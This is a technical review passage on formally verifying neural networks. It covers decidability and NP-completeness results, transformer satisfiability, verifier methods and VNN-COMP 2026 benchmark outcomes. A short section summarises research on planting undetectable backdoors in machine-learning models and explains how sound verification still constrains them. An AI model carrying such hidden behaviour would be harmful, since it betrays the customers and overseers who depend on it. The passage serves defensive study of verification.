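A second network can also help exclude meaningless inputs. An *autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce its own input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues required high confidence from a digit classifier only on images that an autoencoder reproduced closely. Without this condition, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to the original data. The two counterexamples they show from tests with the condition were much more like digits. This partly answers Wing's question about how to specify unseen data, although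 the autoencoder itself learned from a sample of data.

The proof now depends on g, which is another implicit model. If both networks miss a stop sign half covered by snow, the requirement holds even though the car does not brake. If they disagree, engineers cannot tell from the counterexample alone which network is wrong. Xie and colleagues recommend training the two on different data, preferably with different designs, and suggest that regulators or testing organisations could provide specification networks. That would make shared mistakes less likely, but "stop sign" would still have no written definition, and somebody would still have to test g on photographs.

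### From metres to input vectors

Even when people can state a requirement in ordinary units, the network may not use them. Developers usually convert measurements to a standard range before passing them to a network, and may convert its outputs back. This makes it difficult to connect proofs on the two sides of the conversion, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the *embedding gap*. Their language, Vehicle, lets people write a requirement once, in the terms of the problem, and translates it automatically for the verifier.

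Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide, with a crosswind. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre and returns a change in sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m. The proof has three parts:

1. Any controller that meets a certain condition keeps the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in the proof assistant Agda.
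2. If a network meets the translated condition on its raw inputs and outputs, then the network together with its conversions meets the original condition.
3. The particular network that they trained meets the translated condition. A verifier called Marabou proved this.

Let c be the current reading and p the previous one. The condition is that if both lie between −3.25 and 3.25 m, the output y must satisfy

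−1.25 < y + 2c − p < 1.25.

If the car kept drifting at the same rate, the next reading would be c + (c − p), or 2c − p. The network therefore has to cancel the expected position to within 1.25. No constant output can do this, because it would have to be negative when both readings are 3 and positive when both are −3.

The network does not receive c and p in metres, however. The conversion maps the range from −4 to 4 m onto the range from 0 to 1, so c = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4, where x₀ and x₁ are now the network's two inputs. Substituting these gives

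2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25,

for inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. This is the same requirement, but an engineer who knows about cars could hardly check it by eye. With two inputs, people could still do the conversion by hand. For networks with tens of thousands of inputs, they need a program, and a mistake in it would mean that the verifier proved the wrong requirement. Daggitt and colleagues therefore proved in Agda that their translation for the verifier is sound.

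Some conversions preserve meaning less well. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a "no" or "yes" input, which developers might encode as 0 or 1. A verifier can consider only those two values, but each input restricted in this way makes the search require much more computation. The common shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof still covers both real answers, but a counterexample may have a value such as 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

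Vehicle does not extend what the verifier can prove. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Vehicle would reject the requirement that a network's stopping distance be at least v²/10. For speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, an engineer could instead require at least 3v − 20, which is never less than v²/10 in that range, but some networks that meet the original requirement would then fail. Vehicle also helps only after somebody has found a requirement to translate. Daggitt and colleagues call their own car example a toy scenario and say that their method does not yet apply easily to vision and language, where people lack clear criteria for correctness.

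### Which requirements people can write

The table sorts common requirements by the inputs for which people can state them.

| Requirement | Inputs for which people can state it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income never turns an approval into a refusal | All | Who should get a loan |
| Changing only a sensitive feature does not change the decision | All | Effects of linked features |
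| No "clear of conflict" when an aircraft approaches from directly ahead | All in a stated range | Which turn to advise |
| The controller keeps the car on the road | All allowed by a model of the car and wind | Whether the model fits the real car |
| Small pixel changes do not alter the label | Those near labelled examples | All other images |
| Slightly rotating or darkening a picture does not alter the label | Those made from labelled examples | New scenes |
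| The answer is "yes" exactly when there is a pedestrian | No general statement known | |
| A language model's replies are honest | No general statement known | |
| A language model's replies are harmless | No general statement known | |

Some requirements for a language model can be stated precisely, such as that its replies must never contain a password from a given list. This requirement covers every possible conversation, but a reply that spells a password backwards would satisfy it.

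"Honest" is much harder to specify. Whether a statement is true often depends on facts outside the conversation. On many accounts, honesty also depends on whether the statement matches what the speaker believes, so a specification would have to identify something like a belief inside the network. VNN-LIB, the standard format for giving requirements to network verifiers, cannot express properties of hidden neurons, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. A new format could remove that restriction, but somebody would still have to say which pattern of neurons counts as a belief.

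Whether a reply is harmless depends on the reader and the circumstances. An answer about the lethal dose of a medicine may help a nurse prevent an accident and help someone else cause a death. A model that always returned an empty reply would satisfy most simple definitions of harmlessness, much as the constant classifier satisfies robustness. Developers could train a second model on people's judgements of harmful replies and use it as a specification network. A proof would then show that the second model never classifies the first model's replies as harmful, but people would still have to test whether its classifications were right.

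## Theorems on what can be decided and at what cost

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case after finitely many steps. By this measure, checking whether a model meets a written requirement is easier for an ordinary trained network than for a general program, but the check can take a long time.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

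Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. It follows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it answers "brake" at every distance below 10 m. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then applies a correct braking rule. The new program has the braking property if P stops and lacks it if P runs for ever, because then it never answers. A perfect checker for this property could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

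The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. People can still prove properties of a particular program, as the seL4 team did. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle someone could run a program until it stops or repeats a state. But even a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

Many explicit models have no loops, so the theorem does not apply to them. The braking rule, for example, only compares products of real numbers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, credits Alfred Tarski with proving that all statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable. The corresponding statements about whole numbers are not decidable in general. Decidability therefore depends on the kind of calculation a model performs, not on who or what produced it.

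### Why a ReLU network is decidable

A fixed ReLU network has no loops either, and it is piecewise linear. Each neuron is either off, returning 0, or on, returning its weighted sum. With every neuron set to "on" or "off", the network reduces to a single linear formula. If the requirement is also linear, *linear programming*, a standard fast method for systems of linear inequalities, can determine whether any input fits those settings and breaks the requirement. There are finitely many combinations of settings, so checking them all always ends.

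One of Bollig's examples has two inputs, three ReLUs and untidy weights of the kind that training produces:

0.07 + 0.24 ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to approximate the larger input. Suppose the requirement is that, for inputs from 0 to 10, the output is within 0.1 of the larger one. The first neuron never switches off in this range, and the other two divide the inputs into three regions:

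- Where x₂ is at least x₁, the output exceeds the larger input by 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂. This lies between −0.006 and 0.07.
- Where x₂ is smaller than x₁ but at least about 0.0885x₁, the excess is 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂, which has the same limits.
- Where x₂ is smaller still, the second neuron is off and the excess is 0.07 + 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0 it reaches 0.853.

The requirement fails for the pair (10, 0), for which the network returns 10.853. If the requirement had allowed an error of 0.9, the same three formulas would have proved that the network meets it.

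The method depends on ReLUs being made of straight pieces, but some networks instead use smooth curves that involve exponentials, such as sigmoid and tanh. Bollig shows that deciding general statements about networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to Tarski's problem about the exponential function. Nobody knows whether that problem is decidable.

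### How the cost grows

Two choices per neuron give about a million combinations for 20 neurons and about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ for 600. An algorithm can often skip most of them, but probably not always. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that someone can check quickly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

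To show that a problem is this hard, people translate a known NP-complete problem into it. Here the known problem is *Boolean satisfiability*. It starts with a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes them all true. The translation into a network goes as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
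2. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). The clause fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and then the neuron returns 1. For the other seven combinations of 0 and 1 it returns 0.
3. The inputs might also take values in between. If they all equal 0.5, this neuron returns 0, and so does the neuron for any other clause with three different variables, even when the clauses contradict each other. To exclude such inputs, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x. This equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends.
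4. The output is the sum of all these terms. None of them can be negative, so the output is 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

The requirement "the output is always above 0" therefore holds exactly when no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses. A verifier that always decided this requirement quickly would also solve satisfiability quickly. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network needs a single hidden layer of 600 ReLUs, one for each clause and two for each variable.

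*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses an equivalent construction to prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, zero and one positive. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because this also limits the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

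The theorem is correct, but Sälzer and Lange also found that its first published proof was flawed in both directions. Katz and colleagues had included a step to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it accepted every value in between. They had also proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-off pattern of the neurons, which linear programming can check quickly.

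This hardness does not come from training. The clauses at the start of the translation are an explicit model, a list of logical rules, and deciding whether such rules contradict each other is just as hard. For formulas with multiplication, such as the braking rule, the algorithm that Bollig cites takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-completeness describes how the time grows for the hardest instances, and does not determine whether most practical instances are easy or intractable. In the network built from clauses, every neuron can switch on or off as the inputs range from 0 to 1. A proof of local robustness considers a much smaller set of inputs. If a neuron's weighted sum stays between 2 and 3 throughout that set, the neuron is always on, and the verifier can skip the case where it is off. When simple bounds show that 585 of 600 neurons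 are fixed on or off, the other 15 leave at most 2^15 = 32,768 combinations to check.

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, the theorem rules out a complete verifier that runs in polynomial time on every network. It doesn't guarantee that trained networks are easy to verify, so how well verifiers work on them has to be found by experiment. Belle, Benedikt and colleagues reported in *Logic and Neural Networks* (2025) that existing methods did not scale to very deep networks.

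### Recurrent networks

A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each item. This is a loop, so when sequences can have any length, the number of possible on-off patterns is no longer finite.

If the numbers are exact, the state can also serve as unlimited memory. A number s between 0 and 1 can store a list of binary digits. To put a new digit b at the front, the network replaces s with (s + b)/2, so putting a 1 at the front turns the binary number 0.101 into 0.1101. With this memory, a network can imitate any program. Bollig's notes therefore treat it as undecidable whether a recurrent network accepts any sequence at all.

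Rounding removes the unlimited memory, because a 32-bit number cannot hold a hundred digits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, in this case 2^(kD) of them. A verifier can in principle explore them all, so the question becomes decidable. But ten 32-bit numbers already give about 2 × 10⁹⁶ states, too many to check one by one.

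### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use a step called *attention*. For each position in a text, this step computes scores for other positions and collects information from them. Practical models use *softmax* attention, a weighted average in which positions with higher scores get more weight. Theorists often study *hard* attention, which uses only the positions with the highest score.

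Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked whether an algorithm can decide if a transformer that classifies texts accepts at least one text. A verifier needs such an algorithm to prove, for example, that a filter accepts no text in which a key lacks its required value.

Whether a transformer with hard attention accepts any text at all is undecidable. The proof uses a puzzle about tiles, each of which may stand only next to certain others. No algorithm can decide in general whether some triangular arrangement, of any size, leads from a given first tile to a given last one. A text can list the tiles row by row. Two layers of a transformer work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text, a third compares neighbouring tiles, and a fourth collects the results. The transformer accepts a text exactly when the arrangement it lists is valid,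 so an algorithm that could decide whether the transformer accepts any text would also solve the puzzle. The numbers in the computation need more digits as the text gets longer, but only about as many as the position has.

If the number of bits is fixed, a transformer eventually cannot tell distant positions apart. For transformers with repeating position codes, Sälzer and colleagues show that a very long accepted text must contain stretches that can be cut without changing the answer. So if such a transformer accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and searching all texts up to that length decides whether it accepts anything.

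Bergsträßer and colleagues studied a form of hard attention that selects a single position, either from earlier positions only or from later ones only. Even with fixed precision, a transformer of this type can check a counter that runs up to 2^(2ⁿ), while its size grows only as a power of n. The shortest text it accepts can be at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols long. For n = 10 this is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols, far more than anyone could store.

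The table uses two further complexity classes. NEXPTIME is defined like NP, except that checking a solution may take exponential time. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with exponentially growing memory. The hardest problems in either class provably have no fast algorithm, whereas for NP this is believed but unproved.

| Transformer | Precision | Length of text | Deciding whether it accepts any text |
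|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Any | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers | No fixed limit | Any | Undecidable |
| Hard attention to a single earlier or later position | Fixed | Any | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
| Softmax or hard attention, repeating position codes | Fixed | Any | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Hard attention | No fixed limit | At most n | Decidable, NP-complete if the cost is measured against n |

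Sälzer and colleagues left the softmax case open in 2024. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports that Sälzer and other co-authors settled it in 2026 for two layers, but the one-layer case remains open. The same paper adds a result close to practice, that proving a given output never occurs is coNP-complete for transformers with two attention layers, rounded arithmetic and a limit on text length. coNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems where a single counterexample certifies the answer "no".

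### Which assumptions fit real systems

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) notes that deployed transformers use a fixed number of bits, and developers also limit the length of the text these models accept. The undecidability results remove at least one of these limits. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that such models can imitate any program, but it also multiplies the attention scores by log n for a text of length n. Without this scaling, softmax attention could not single out one position as the text grows. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), relating such theorems to trained models is still a central challenge.

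Verifying a fixed transformer with a length limit is therefore decidable, but this helps little in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments already allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten items.

A language model in use also runs in a loop, writing text and reading it back. If the text can grow without limit, it can serve as the unlimited memory that Rice's theorem requires. A length limit removes that memory, but many systems built around a language model can also save files and run programs. Their memory is still finite, so strictly speaking their behaviour is decidable, as it is for any program on a real computer, but in practice they are as hard to analyse as general software.

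Sälzer and colleagues stress that undecidability rules out only methods that are automatic, sound and complete at once, so methods that are sound but incomplete remain possible. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes such methods, which compute outer bounds on a transformer's outputs but often raise false alarms.

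### Is alignment undecidable?

An AI system is *aligned* if it behaves as people intend. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. The argument is valid if "arbitrary AI model" includes every possible program.

Developers need to verify one particular network, or a family of networks with the same design, not every possible program. A fixed network with limited inputs and rounded arithmetic is not a general program. Developers can also choose what to build. If they accept only models they have proved aligned, they will reject some aligned models, but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent them from finding acceptable ones. Melo and colleagues similarly propose building systems from components already proved aligned, with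 a guarantee that the system always stops.

The argument also relies on a precise definition of "aligned". No such definition exists, and "honest" and "harmless" lack one too. For present models, the missing definition and the computation the search requires are much more serious obstacles than undecidability.

A system that writes and runs new programs comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Engineers could still require a proof that each program is safe before it runs, and accept that this requirement will sometimes block a safe program.

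### Behaviour that someone has hidden

NP-completeness leaves open whether hard cases occur in practice, but people can use cryptography to construct them deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, if certain problems used in cryptography have no efficient solution, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test of its answers can detect. They also showed that for some kinds of model, even full access to the parameters does not help.

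The theorem rules out a general and efficient detector of planted behaviour. A customer who finds nothing wrong with a model from an untrusted supplier therefore cannot conclude that it contains no planted behaviour. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour unintentionally.

It also does not rule out proof. If the planted behaviour breaks a written requirement, a sound verifier will never report that requirement as proved, however well the supplier has hidden the behaviour. The verifier may run out of time before it finds the counterexample, but a customer who insists on a completed proof would then refuse the model. An honest supplier would therefore have to provide a model for which a verifier can complete the proof.

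## Proofs computed for particular trained networks

Although the problem is NP-complete, many checks of trained networks finish in seconds. Verifiers first compute outer bounds on the output, which is quick. Where the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into smaller ones and then bound each of those. A network with two neurons is enough to show both steps.

### A proof for two neurons

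The network computes

t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5),

and the specification is that t(x) < 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. This is true. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. A person can see this on a graph, but a verifier has to work it out from the weights:

1. *Interval bounds.* Since x is at most 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest output these ranges allow is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, which is not below 0.6. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's value at x = 1 with the second neuron's value at x = 0.5 or less, and no single input gives both.
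2. *The triangle relaxation.* The verifier now keeps x in the calculation. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two ends. Together with the lines 0 and x below the graph, this line forms a triangle. Replacing the first ReLU by its upper line gives t(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), which is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. This is better, but still no proof.
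3. *Splitting.* The first neuron switches on at x = 0, so the verifier treats the two sides separately. From −1 to 0 both neurons are off, and the output is exactly 0. From 0 to 1 the first ReLU equals x, so the bound becomes x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), which is at most 0.5. Both results are below 0.6, and every input lies on one side or the other, so the proof is complete.

The second neuron can still be on or off when x is between 0 and 1, but the verifier did not have to check those cases separately.

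If the specification had been t(x) < 0.4, the bound of 0.5 would not have proved it. The verifier would then have split again at x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on. With no neuron left undecided, the formula in each piece would have been exact, and the verifier would have found the counterexample x = 0.5. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons to split on, so this method is complete.

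Most verifiers first look for a counterexample by moving an input in the direction that raises the output. From x = 0.2, one step of 0.25 leads to 0.45, which breaks the limit of 0.4. From x = −0.5 the search fails because t is flat there, even though a counterexample exists, so a failed search does not prove that the network stays within the limit.

### From two neurons to many thousands

Linear programming can handle the triangles of all the neurons together, but it becomes slow for large networks. *Linear bound propagation* is faster because it keeps only one line above each neuron's graph and one below. The line below ReLU(z) can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. Using this line for the second neuron gives

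t(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

For α = 0 the right-hand side can reach 1, and for α = 1 it can reach 3. At α = 0.25 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.75, the same as the full triangle gives. A verifier can search for a good α by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until a linear formula in the inputs bounds the output.

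Other verifiers use *zonotopes*, which describe a set as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. If x is the unknown e₁, then ReLU(x) lies within 0.25 of 0.5e₁ + 0.25, so the verifier writes it as 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where e₂ is a new unknown that stands for the error. The same method applied to the second neuron gives t a range of −0.5 to 0.75, which is wider than the true range of 0 to 0.5.

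Repeated splitting is called *branch and bound*. Verifiers can split the inputs or the neurons. With interval bounds alone, repeatedly halving the inputs also proves t(x) < 0.6, but it takes six pieces instead of two. Splitting inputs works well when there are few inputs. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, halving the range of each value once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers split on neurons instead and try to choose those that improve the bound most.

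*Mixed-integer programming* gives each undecided neuron a switch d that must be 0 or 1. The output y of the first neuron in the example must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ d, y ≤ x + 1 − d.

These conditions force y = 0 when d = 0 and y = x when d = 1. If d may take any value from 0 to 1, adding the last two conditions gives 2y ≤ x + 1, which is the upper side of the triangle again. A general-purpose solver then selects which switches to fix and in what order.

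*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) combines logical search with a solver for arithmetic. Reluplex, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, is an SMT verifier. It first treats the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated numbers and looks for values that satisfy all the linear conditions. To find an input with t = 0.6, it might try x = 0, with 0.6 as the first neuron's output and 0 as the second's. The first output is wrong because ReLU(0) is 0. Raising x to 0.6 repairs it, but the second neuron's output must then be 0.1, which lowers t to 0.4. When such repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits on a neuron. NeuralSAT, a newer SMT verifier, also records which combinations of on and off have failed, so that it doesn't try them again.

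### The ACAS Xu networks, then and now

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. To replace the system's large table of advice, engineers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter all 45 fit into less than 3 megabytes. A network scores the five possible pieces of advice, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

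*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current verifiers perform on these networks. It uses ten properties (Cordeiro and colleagues counted nine). One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks.

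The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 each verifier had 116 seconds per check, and three of them settled all 186. One of the three, PyRAT, took 1 to 3 seconds for each of the first 46. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, but methods also matter, since NNV, another verifier run on the same type of machine, took about 19 seconds or more for nearly all of the same checks.

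The verifiers proved 139 of the 186 claims and refuted 47. Some of the refuted claims may be weak evidence about the design, because the original team extended the first four properties to all 45 networks only in later work. None of the ten properties requires a network to agree with the table it replaced. Each property also covers only a single decision, so proving all ten would not rule out a collision after a series of individually acceptable decisions.

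The 2026 contest added a set of 50 checks called "monotonic_acasxu", and four verifiers refuted every one. The organisers have not yet published a description of the set, so it is hard to judge how serious the failures are.

### What verifiers settled in 2026

VNN-COMP is the annual contest for such programs. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an edition with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of related checks. A benchmark is regular if at least half of the participants vote for it. The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks, 6 extended benchmarks and 13 verifiers.

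The organisers run all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100, however many checks the benchmark contains. The correct answer is usually unknown in advance, so if two verifiers give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that the organisers can run through the network.

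α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular checks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of all the checks come from safeNLP, a benchmark with a very small network, and without it the share settled is 91%.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 checks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The organisers recorded no wrong verdict from it in the regular track, although nobody has proved that the program is sound.

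SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of how much splitting contributes, because it searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs. The gap is wider because it returned no results on some benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, where it did take part, it proved 54 of the 139 true claims.

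The table gives the winner's results on eight regular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Lattice networks (TLL) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
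| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary image is safe from small changes. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the proposers first removed the images that a quick method could verify. For the transformers, they also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample.

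The traffic-sign networks are accurate but far from robust. Two of the three classify more than 95% of German road-sign images correctly. The checks allow every pixel to change by 1 to 15 steps on a scale of 255, and no verifier proved any of these checks. The networks use *binarised* weights, each of which is +1 or −1, and few of the verifiers handled them.

One benchmark bases its test cases on the proof of NP-completeness. Its proposer generated 100 random lists of clauses, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables each, and translated each list into a one-layer ReLU network much like the one built from clauses above. Four verifiers solved all 100 cases. Networks of this kind with several hundred neurons can therefore be practical to verify, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

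### Why parameter counts mislead

A network with fewer parameters is not always easier to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 of the 200 claims about transformers with 76,000 parameters unresolved.

The VGG16 specifications allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The network's first layer uses filters that each cover 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 9 of that layer's 50,176 positions. The verifier only has to calculate a constant at each of the others. The change spreads in later layers, but many neurons still have such narrow ranges that they stay either on or off for every allowed input.

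The transformer checks let all 3,072 values vary at once, each by at most 1/255. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the pixels. If two numbers each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, a range twice as wide. The softmax step then introduces exponentials. To make verification feasible, the researchers built transformers with only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a version that is easier to verify. These networks classify about 60% of images correctly.

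Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, and no other verifier's results contradict them. But the benchmark's proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so an unsound proof would be hard to expose. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for every verifier to produce machine-checkable proofs.

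The lattice networks illustrate the same point with the opposite case. The largest has 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs, and five verifiers settled every check in the set.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more neurons that are on for some of the inputs being checked and off for others, which gives a verifier more cases to consider. In the Relusplitter benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 checks and SuperSimple settled 52.

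### Training a network so that a verifier can succeed

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. *Certified training* does this by including the verifier's bounds in the error that training reduces. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a stop sign a score of 3.5 for "stop sign" and 2 for "speed limit". Interval bounds show that when the pixels change slightly, the first score stays between 2 and 5 and the second between 1 and 3. Ordinary training uses only the original scores, which already give the correct answer. Certified training uses the worst combination within the bounds, 2 for "stop sign" and 3 for "speed limit", and adjusts the weights until the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for the others.

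Interval bounds overstate the range when neurons cancel each other out. For t(x), they gave an upper limit of 1 when the true maximum was 0.5. A network can lower such bounds by avoiding cancellation, but this rules out some functions that fit the data better. Current methods put less weight on the bounds during training. MTL-IBP, which produced the networks in the next table, blends the error from interval bounds with the error on images that an attack has altered.

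*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer stays the same throughout a given ball around the image. Ladner and colleagues report it for six networks they describe as state of the art. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had a time limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
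|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on it. Allowing each pixel to change by 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness scale, lowers accuracy to about 85%. At 8/255, about 3% of the scale, accuracy drops below 60%, and a proof exists for only about a third of the images. A road-sign detector with these figures would be too inaccurate to use in a car, even if its proofs were rigorous.

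The two networks in the first rows show that a verifier's limits can make it hard to judge how robust a network is. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but also far more unsettled images. If every unsettled image turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The wide network might therefore be the more robust of the two, but nobody can currently tell.

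For controllers with a few inputs, training for verification can work much better. One benchmark, proposed by the team behind α,β-CROWN, contains a controller for a small aircraft with four rotors, which its developers trained together with a *Lyapunov function*. This is a number computed from the aircraft's state that must keep falling as the aircraft settles, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each resolved all 80 checks, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. The checks compute the aircraft's motion with a third small network, trained to imitate the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

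### Networks inside a control loop

A controller works in a loop, where each action changes its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly exercise in verifying such loops, which applied four verifiers to 12 benchmarks. A verifier starts from a set of possible states and calculates every command the network might give. It then uses the equations of motion to work out where the system could be next, and repeats the process from that new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

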